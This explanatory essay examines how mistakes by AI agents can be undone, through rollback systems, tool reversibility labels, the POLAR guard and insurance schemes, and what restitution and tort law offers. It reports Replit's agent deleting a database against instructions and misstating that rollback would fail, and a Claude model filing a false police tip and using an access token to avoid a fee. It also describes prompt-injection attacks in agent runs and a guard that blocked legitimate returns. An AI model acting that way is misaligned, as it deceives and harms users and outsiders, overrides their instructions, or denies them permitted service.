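4. If the score is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

In one example, a repair raises the score from 12 to 18 while it is running but then lowers the score to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a repair raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and the score returns to 15.

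STRATUS blocks any command it has no way to reverse. It can sometimes replace a destructive command with a safer one, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. This is probably the most useful idea in the design, because it ensures there will be something to restore.

Chen and colleagues prove that the score can never end up higher than it was at the start, but the proof assumes that every undo is perfect. They accept that this is hard in practice, particularly when a command affects something outside the system. The score also doesn't measure everything, so a repair that clears every alert but sends customers the wrong invoices would pass.

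With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, against six for the next best agent. In a second benchmark, ITBench, it solved nine of 18, while the comparison agent had a success rate of 9.2%. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because in eight ITBench problems STRATUS just restarted the failed components. This worked because the simulated faults did not survive a restart, but a real fault, such as a wrong setting, often would.

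The best evidence for undoing failed repairs comes from a comparison on AIOpsLab that used the same model throughout. With one attempt per problem, STRATUS solved two of the 13. When it could retry but not undo the previous attempt's changes, it solved three. When it undid each failed attempt before retrying, it solved nine. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but a difference of six is unlikely to be due to chance. The extra attempts took time, and STRATUS averaged over 13 minutes a problem, compared with less than four for the next best agent.

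### Reversibility Classes

STRATUS works with a limited set of commands, but a general-purpose agent may have hundreds of tools from different suppliers. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes labelling each tool with a Reversibility Class, which indicates how far a user can reverse the tool's effects.

| Class | Can the user undo the action? | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
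| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Reading a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | Nearly, at a limited and knowable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
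| R4, irreversible | No | Sending content to outsiders | Never act without approval |

An action has to meet three conditions to count as exactly restorable:

- There is a complete record of the earlier state.
- The user can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Hardly any rescinded contract would meet these requirements. Courts accept estimates where records are missing, and a buyer normally needs the seller or a judge to get the price back. In Salt's case, it also did not matter that other people had seen the car. Most rescissions would be R2 or R3 on this scale.

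The third condition makes sense for software because agents handle a lot of information, and deleting a leaked customer list achieves little once other companies have copies.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, they considered only 31 exactly restorable.

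These are draft ratings made with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, reached a decision on 148 and agreed with the draft on 75. Sufi rated 67 higher than the draft and six lower.

The review was not independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors and approved AI-suggested ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate does not apply to the whole list.

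Still, Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 R1 ratings and moved the other 30 to a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on the company using the tool as well as the tool itself. For example, whether a file edit can be reversed may depend on whether the company keeps backups.

Their system partly allows for this by letting a company lower a tool's class if it arranges to save the earlier state before each use. If the save fails, the original class applies again. The company cannot lower the class of an action that discloses information.

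Many tools come with simpler labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with their own ratings for 481 tools, and the two disagreed on 118. The existing labels have no category for compensable actions, so a booking with a $20 cancellation fee might get the same label as one that can't be canceled.

### Would the classes stop a harmful action?

Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of them, an attacker had planted instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. The attack succeeded in 47 of those 949 runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

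Their guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule, requiring approval for any action that changes something, would have caught 18. The difference comes entirely from requests for web pages. The simpler rule treats these as harmless reading, but a request can carry information to whoever runs the website. The guard treats a web request as a possible leak if the agent has already read data in the same session. When Waghmare and Sufi set the guard to treat web requests as ordinary reading, it also caught only 18.

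The guard triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, against 1,895 for the simpler rule. Nine more requests are a small burden for the 11 extra actions, but both rules interrupt the user about three times in every two runs. People who receive that many requests may start approving them without reading. The replay could not test this because it had no user to answer them.

### Restoring an old copy can erase later work

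Suppose the purchasing agent wrongly changes the sealing machine's service date in a shared file on Monday. On Tuesday, a technician adds a paragraph about spare parts to the same file. On Wednesday, the company discovers the error and restores Sunday's copy. This returns the file to exactly how it was before the agent changed it, but also deletes the technician's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit, using four small text files. The results were the same for all four.

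| Method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole old copy | Restores the file | Erases the later work | Erases the later work |
| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Restores the file | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Restores the file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work | Leaves the file alone |

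They found the same problem in Git, which programmers use to track versions of code. An agent saved a version, and then a contributor saved another. The usual undo command removed the contributor's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on the disk. The command also failed when there was no later edit. When the agent's change completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge had been under way. Waghmare and Sufi had rated this tool R1.

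In SQLite, a widely used database program, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but also destroyed the row. A safer method was available when the agent had only changed a value. The undo command first checked that the value was still the one the agent had written, and did nothing if someone had changed it since.

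Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for weaknesses, so the results do not show how often such losses happen. They also tested only edits made one after another, not what happens if a colleague is typing while the rollback runs.

### How does this compare with the law on third parties?

Restoring the whole old copy treats the agent's edit like a void contract. Everyone who built on the edit loses their work, however innocent they were, just as Cundy had to pay for the handkerchiefs. Refusing to restore a file after a later edit is more like the bar that protects a good-faith purchaser. Merging is better than either when it works, because the company gets rid of the error and the technician keeps the paragraph, whereas a court can't divide a labelling machine between its old owner and a bakery.

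The comparison has limits, because legal protection depends on whether the third party paid and acted in good faith, while these software checks only detect whether something has changed. They would equally protect an attacker's edit or a second mistake by the same agent. If an agent edited the file wrongly at 9.00 and again at 9.01, the second edit could block the reversal of the first. The company therefore needs a record of who made each change, so that it can undo both of the agent's edits and keep the technician's.

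The technician also has no legal right to stop the company from erasing a paragraph in its own file. The check is useful because it makes the company decide whether to erase it, instead of finding out afterwards that it is gone.

Some later work depends on a change without altering the same file. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of someone who installs one piece of software and then a second that needs the first to run. Removing the first breaks the second, but a program that looks only for files changed twice would find no conflict. The packaging company has the same difficulty if it returns the sealing machine and is left with film that fits no other model. Gyawali and colleagues say that to detect such cases automatically, the system would have to trace every file that programs read and get hints from the programs themselves.

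### POLAR looks for an undo sequence before acting

An agent can avoid some of these problems by checking, before it takes an action, whether it could undo it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a program called POLAR that does this. When an agent proposes an action, POLAR works backwards through a set of handwritten rules to find steps that would reverse it. If it finds none, it blocks the action.

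If it does find a sequence, it scores each step between 0 and 1. A step that only partly compensates for an action gets this score:

*score = w × (1 − loss)*

Here *w* is how confident the rule's author is that the step works, and *loss* is the share the user would not get back. Suppose an agent is about to book a flight, and the rule for cancelling it has a *w* of 0.95 and a *loss* of 0.20 for the airline's fee. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.76. POLAR requires at least 0.80, so it blocks the booking. With a *loss* of 0.10, the score would be 0.855 and the booking could go ahead.

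A step that exactly reverses an action has no loss, so its score is *w*. An action scores 0 if it uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system, as sending an email does.

A sequence gets the score of its weakest step. If three steps score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.76, the sequence scores 0.76 and fails. This rule makes sense when a step cannot work at all, because one missing step can spoil the whole reversal. It works less well for money, because ten cancellations that score 0.81 each would pass even though the customer would pay ten fees. POLAR adds up the losses, but it uses the total only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

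The formula also combines the chance that a cancellation will work with the share of the price it would recover. A cancellation that is 95% certain to work and loses 20% of the price scores 0.76, and so does one that is 80% certain and loses 5%. A judge would first ask whether restoration was possible, then work out the allowance. A company would probably want to know which risk it was taking.

### Did POLAR help?

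Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models acting as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. For each of the 18 combinations of model and business, they attempted 150 runs with POLAR and 150 without a guard. They then compared the average task reward, the benchmark's measure of how well the agent did its job.

The reward rose in eight combinations, fell in nine and barely changed in one. The largest gains were at the airline, where the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 0.291 to 0.473. The two stronger models got worse there. At the shop, five of the six models got worse, and the reward for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

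The losses at the shop probably occurred because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which its rules classed as having outside effects. It blocked these actions more often than any others there, and refused 150 returns by gpt-oss-120B alone. Customers often return goods to undo a purchase, so POLAR, which was meant to keep actions reversible, was stopping customers from reversing their purchases.

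Even the gains at the airline may have little to do with the search for an undo sequence. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues switched off most of the rules, so that POLAR refused nearly every action that would change something. The reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, apparently because a weak agent often makes wrong bookings and does better when it is stopped from making most of them.

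Task reward does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented. An agent can lose reward because a guard stopped a legitimate return, or keep it despite an error that the benchmark does not count. POLAR blocked 1,745 actions across the tests, and nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless. Kang and colleagues also did not run the undo sequences that POLAR found, so they do not know how many would have worked.

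## What can be done when restoration is impossible?

POLAR blocks actions that it finds no way to undo, but any such guard will miss some irreversible actions. Suppose the packaging company's agents make four mistakes, and restoration fails for a different reason each time.

| Why restoration fails | What the agent did | What money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has destroyed the thing | Sent the wrong machine to a scrap dealer, who shredded it | Buy another, if one is for sale |
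| Other people know the information | Emailed an employee's medical report to every supplier | Compensate for distress and lost earnings |
| A person has suffered harm or lost time | Restarted a conveyor while a visiting electrician was working on it, and he lost a finger | Pay for treatment and lost wages |
| Others have acted on the result | Sent out a false recall notice for packaging film, and 40 shops threw away the food wrapped in it | Pay for the food |

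Money is almost as good as restoration when the loss is an ordinary machine, but it is a poor substitute for a finger. The recall notice is the only mistake whose damage the company can still limit. A correction won't bring back the discarded food, but it may stop another shop from throwing its stock away, so the company should send one before it argues about compensation.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

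People can also mistakenly think that restoration is impossible. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without showing him first, but it deleted his production database, the live database that holds an app's real records.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data "manually". Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced that "the rollback did work". Both accounts could be true if he started the rollback by hand. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already stated in its quick-start guide that a rollback covered database changes.

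An agent's statement that data has gone forever is therefore weak evidence, and a customer should quickly check the documentation or ask the supplier before giving up. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, its Core plan now includes seven days of history for production databases, so a customer on that plan who notices a deletion on the eighth day may be too late.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). The company also began separating development databases from production ones, so an agent working on a draft could not reach live records.

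A refund returns the price of the service, which may be far less than the value of a lost database. If Lemkin had never recovered his data, an English court would probably have asked whether Replit had provided its service with reasonable care, and whether its terms validly limited what it had to pay. He could not easily have sued as though Replit had destroyed a machine, because the Court of Appeal held in 2014 that nobody can possess an electronic database in the way they possess goods.

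### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Unlike Lemkin, who had a contract with Replit, the Philadelphia police had no contract covering what an Anthropic model did to them a year later.

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in its tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the page did not describe a culprit. The tip included a request for the police to get in touch, but the model had left the contact fields empty.

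Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it from submitting forms.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That was partly luck, because the tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. The police did not explain why. They learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (8 October, by Anthropic's account), and they called the two-month delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they also demanded that technology companies take "all appropriate steps" to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

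When Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 of the 81 days had already passed. A strict duty to report would have saved at most nine days, while better monitoring could have saved the other 72.

Rescission is no help here because it undoes an agreed exchange, and Anthropic and the police had not agreed to exchange anything. Neither side had a price or an asset to return. The police could delete the tip from their records, which in this case would restore them almost completely. But if a detective had spent 30 hours on the tip and questioned an innocent man, any remedy would have to come from rules that do not depend on a contract.

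### What duties apply without a contract?

The most general one is the duty to take reasonable care, which people enforce through the tort of negligence. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring somebody, for which the victim can sue without a contract.) The electrician who lost a finger could sue the packaging company if letting software restart the conveyor was careless.

Claims for purely financial loss are harder to win. The 40 shops have a good claim, because the company addressed the recall notice to them and must have expected them to act on it. Philadelphia's claim for the detective's 30 hours would be weaker, because American courts have often refused to let a city charge a wrongdoer for ordinary police work unless a statute allows it.

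The innocent man might also struggle to sue for defamation, because English courts generally don't allow such claims over statements to the police about a suspected crime. The courts want honest witnesses to come forward. It would be odd to extend that protection to a program that had witnessed nothing, but no rule yet excludes such programs.

Criminal law also fits badly. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that you have none. The tip closely matches that description, but no person at Anthropic knew about the tip until September.

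Data-protection law would cover the employee's medical report. In Britain, the packaging company would usually have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, and tell the employee if the risk to her was high. She could claim compensation for distress or financial loss, but she would have to prove that she had suffered one or the other. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court refused to award damages under an earlier Act for a mere loss of control over personal data.

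Bot Mutiny describes another of Anthropic's cases, in which a model used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Again there was no agreed exchange, but the agency had set a price. If the data was not confidential, an unjust enrichment claim for that fee would put right most of what had happened.

### Damages for a false statement

When the parties do have a contract, damages can often replace rescission if it has become impossible. Suppose the packaging company's agent mistakenly sends the sealing machine for scrap. A month later, the company learns from the manufacturer's records that the machine was four years old when the company bought it as new. The company paid £40,000 for a machine worth £24,000, and the worn motor had already cost it £2,500 in lost production.

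If the seller lied, the company can sue for deceit. It recovers the £16,000 it overpaid and the £2,500, a total of £18,500. It does not recover the £24,000 that the machine was really worth, because its own agent caused that loss. Damages for deceit cover all the loss that results directly from the lie, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

Deceit requires someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If the seller's AI agent wrote "new", the company has to show that a person had that state of mind. A sales manager who leaves the agent running despite knowing that it invents answers about the age of machines might well count as not caring.

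The company has an easier route in England under section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*. The seller is liable as if it had been fraudulent "unless he proves that he had reasonable ground to believe and did believe" the statement, so the company does not have to show carelessness. According to a study guide from Oxford University Press, courts have controversially read the section as allowing damages on a wide basis. A seller who was only careless can therefore be liable for as much as one who lied.

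The wording creates a problem for sellers that use AI agents because it requires an actual belief as well as reasonable grounds. If no human at the seller had thought about this machine, the seller cannot easily prove that it "did believe" the machine was new. A court might accept a general belief in the stock records if the agent took its answer from them. It should be much less willing to do so if the agent had no access to those records.

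The seller also cannot simply rely on small print disclaiming responsibility for its agent's statements. Under section 3 of the Act, a term that excludes liability for misrepresentation in a contract between businesses has no effect unless the seller shows that it is reasonable. A clause telling buyers to confirm a machine's age with a named employee might be reasonable, especially if buyers can easily reach that employee.

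### Paying the value of the asset

A court can also apply the idea of rescission but order payment of an asset's value in place of its return. In *Mahoney v Purnell* (1996), a man had sold his shares in a hotel company to his son-in-law under undue influence. The company then went into liquidation, so returning the shares would have been pointless. The High Court ordered the son-in-law to pay what the shares had been worth, less what he had paid for them.

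In that case the defendant could no longer return the asset, whereas the packaging company is the victim and has scrapped the machine it needs to return. If a court lets it pay £24,000 instead, it gets its £40,000 back and ends up £16,000 better off, which matches the main part of its damages for deceit. With rescission, however, the company would not have to prove fraud or carelessness, because an honest misstatement is enough.

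### Damages in place of rescission

Section 2(2) of the 1967 Act also allows damages for an honest misstatement, but only in place of rescission. The buyer must be entitled to rescind and must claim in legal proceedings that the contract has been, or ought to be, rescinded. The court may then declare that the contract continues and award damages instead, if that would be fair. It must consider how serious the misstatement was, what the buyer would lose if the contract stood, and what the other side would lose if it were rescinded.

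The section mainly protects sellers from a remedy out of proportion to their mistake. They needed this protection because section 1 of the same Act had made it easier to rescind for an innocent misstatement after the parties had performed the contract. In a 1994 case, a builder had paid a council about £5 million for land and then discovered a sewer that nobody had mentioned. Dealing with the sewer would have cost about £18,000, but land prices had fallen by more than half, and the builder wanted its money back. The Court of Appeal found no misrepresentation, but added that if there had been one, it would have awarded damages and left the builder with the land.

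Judges disagreed about whether a buyer who has lost the right to rescind can still get damages. In 1996, Mr Justice Jacob thought so. Building Law Monthly's *Section 2(2) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 Again* reports that two other judges later disagreed with him. In *Salt v Stratstone*, the Court of Appeal sided with those two. Forbes Solicitors' *Can damages be awarded for negligent misrepresentation?* explains that Lord Justice Longmore relied on the words "in lieu of rescission", reasoning that a court cannot award damages in place of a remedy that is no longer available. Salt could still rescind, so the court arguably did not need to decide the point, but HCR Law treats it as settled.

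The result can look perverse. If the county court judge had been right that Salt could no longer return his car, Salt should have received no damages under section 2(2) either. A buyer may get money for an honest misstatement if the machine still exists but none if it has burned down.

Parliament gave sellers a defence in section 2(1) if they had good grounds for what they said, and the rule stops buyers from getting around it. If section 2(2) damages survived the loss of the right to rescind, a buyer could knowingly affirm the contract, keep the machine for three years and then claim money from a seller who had a complete defence under section 2(1). This argument is convincing when the buyer chose to affirm or delay, but weak when a fire destroyed the machine. However, the section's wording does not distinguish between these cases.

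### Should money always stand in for restoration?

The simplest way to close this gap is to follow Lord Burrows and always accept money for what the buyer cannot return. The buyer would then keep both rescission and the chance of damages under section 2(2).

The first difficulty is choosing the valuation date. Suppose a company pays £40,000 for computer chips that are worth only £36,000, because the seller honestly misdescribed them. The market price then falls to £15,000, and the company's agent mistakenly sends the chips for recycling. If the company must pay their value on the day it lost them, it pays £15,000 and gets £40,000 back, a gain of £25,000. If it must pay their value at the date of the contract, it gains only £4,000.

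A company that still had its chips could return them and recover the full £40,000, so the first figure treats destroyed chips like surviving ones. But it also makes an honest seller pay for a fall in the market price of goods it will not get back, and it lets the buyer be careless with them at the seller's expense. The second figure is fairer, and the High Court of Australia used the same measure for the fruit that Kruger could not return.

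The second difficulty is that some things have no price, like the documents in *Halpern*. If the buyer's agent has wiped the only copy of a 20-year archive of customer designs, a judge who awards £30,000 for it is guessing. The seller may also want the property itself back, having agreed to part with it on certain terms.

A buyer who cannot return an asset that has a market price should probably be allowed to pay its value instead, unless the buyer disposed of it after learning of the flaw. If the asset has no market price, a court should be slower to allow rescission and should prefer damages where they are available, since the buyer can usually prove its own loss more easily than the value of what the seller has lost. Some buyers would still have no remedy if the seller made an honest and reasonable mistake.

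### The Agentic Risk Standard

The parties can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on compensation beforehand. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a set of rules for this, called the Agentic Risk Standard. The rules determine who holds the money while an agent works and who pays if it fails, but they do not try to make agents more reliable.

Hua and colleagues use a user called Andy, who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. His assistant, an AI agent, hires another agent to do it:

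1. Both sides sign an agreement that sets out the task, the deadline, a $2 fee and how to tell whether the job has succeeded.
2. Andy's assistant puts the $2 in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it until the job is finished.
3. An underwriter, which acts like an insurer, estimates the risk. It asks Andy for a premium of $0.20 and asks the agent's provider for $1 as collateral, a deposit that the provider loses if a covered failure occurs.
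4. Once both have paid, the system releases Andy's $10 and the agent makes the exchange.
5. An evaluator compares the bank's receipt with the agreement. If the exchange went well, the provider gets its fee and its deposit.

If a covered failure loses the $10, Andy gets the $2 fee back and can claim his $10, up to the limit of the policy. The provider loses its $1 deposit, the underwriter loses $8.80 after counting the premium, and Andy is 20 cents worse off. If Andy declines to pay the premium, or the provider refuses to put up the deposit, the exchange can go ahead only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk.

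For a task such as writing a report, where the user hands over only the fee, escrow is enough without an underwriter.

The standard adds the duty to pay that Google's AP2 lacks, and Hua and colleagues suggest using the two together. Nobody has to reverse the failed exchange or ask a judge to value it afterwards. But someone still has to decide whether the agent failed, so the evaluator, instead of a court, would have to resolve a dispute about a vague instruction.

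### What did the simulation find?

Hua and colleagues tested the idea with a simulation of 5,000 jobs. Their underwriter used two formulas:

*deposit = s × M*

*premium = p × (1 − s) × M × (1 + λ)*

Here *M* is the amount at risk and *p* is the estimated chance of failure. The share that the provider must deposit, *s*, rises with *p*. The markup, *λ*, pays for the underwriter's costs and profit. With $1,000 at risk, a 20% chance of failure, a deposit share of one half and a 10% markup, the provider deposits $500 and the user pays a premium of $110.

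With no markup, 44.6% of users bought cover, and users' average losses were 61% lower than in a market without an underwriter. The underwriter ended with a deficit of 1,412, even though it knew every risk exactly. A 10% markup made it solvent. With a 100% markup, only 12.6% of users bought cover, and average losses were only 24% lower than without an underwriter.

The deposits also prevented some failures, because providers with risky agents often refused to pay and some of those jobs never went ahead. In the runs with different markups, this stopped between 12% and 23% of failures. (The figures for an underwriter that misjudges risks are hard to use, since the paper gives 19% as the highest reduction and then reports 40% to 42%.)

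In one run, the underwriter failed to detect any risk, so its cover was free. 82% of users took it, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of 67,483. The simulation still counted every claim as paid, so users appeared extremely well protected even though the underwriter could not have paid them. The figures for users' losses also leave out premiums, which makes the cover look like better value than it was.

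Hua and colleagues assumed an average failure rate of 15% in their simulation and chose the odds that a provider would pay a deposit, rather than using data from real agents. The results therefore show how the formulas behave, not what cover would cost or how much it would save. Two of the seven researchers work for t54.ai, and the published code appears under the name t54-labs, so the company has an interest in the standard's success. The researchers acknowledge that the hard part is estimating risk, since an underwriter goes bankrupt if its estimates are too low and drives away good providers if they are too high.

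### Which losses does it leave uncovered?

The standard works best for losses that can be measured in money. Hua and colleagues accept that invented facts, bias, defamation, invasions of privacy and psychological harm have no agreed monetary value, and leave them for future research. A user would also bear any loss that exceeds the policy limit or comes from a kind of failure not listed in the policy.

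The parties could make some losses easier to value by agreeing in advance on what the data is worth. Lemkin and Replit, for example, might have valued his database at $50,000 before the agent had access to it. That figure would be a better basis for compensation than a judge's later estimate, though an underwriter would want to see backups before insuring the database for that amount.

A bigger problem is that only the user can file a claim, so people outside the agreement would get nothing, including the electrician, the employee whose medical report leaked and the Philadelphia police. Ordinary liability insurance solves this by paying what the insured person owes to others, as a driver's policy pays an injured pedestrian. Companies that let agents act on the open internet need that kind of cover as well, though a court or a settlement would still have to establish what they owe.

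### Who bears the loss?

Suppose the packaging company uses another firm's purchasing agent, which orders £10,000 worth of boxes with the wrong logo. The printer makes exactly what the agent ordered, and nobody else wants the boxes.

| Approach | Who bears the £10,000 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary contract law | The packaging company |
| Claim against the agent's developer | The developer if it broke a duty, up to any valid limit in its terms, and the company beyond that |
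| Agentic Risk Standard with cover | The agent's provider up to its deposit, then the underwriter up to the policy limit |
| Agentic Risk Standard without cover | The packaging company |
| Card issuer's promise to refund agents' errors | The issuer, if the order departed from a recorded instruction |

The printer is not in the table because it did nothing wrong. If its own agent had caused the mistake by misdescribing the boxes, rescission would shift the loss to the printer, which would have to refund the price and take back boxes it could not sell. Damages under section 2(2) would instead leave the boxes with the packaging company and make the printer pay the difference in value.

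The case for holding developers responsible is strong when the same fault can affect many customers. Replit could separate its databases once for everyone, whereas each customer would have had to discover the danger alone. Users are better able to prevent errors that come from their own instructions. If the packaging company gave its agent an old logo, the developer should not have to pay for the boxes.

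An underwriter is useful when neither party was careless, because it can spread the loss over thousands of jobs. But if it pays for everything, the provider has less reason to improve its agent. In Andy's example, the provider loses only its $1 deposit and its $2 fee when $10 disappears. Higher premiums for agents with bad records would help. Larger deposits would too, although the simulation assumed that providers would often refuse to pay them.

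An injured outsider like the electrician, who never agreed to the developer's terms or the underwriter's limit, should not have to wait while these companies argue. If carelessness caused his injury, it makes most sense for the packaging company to pay him first and then recover what it can from the others, because it put the agent in charge of the conveyor.
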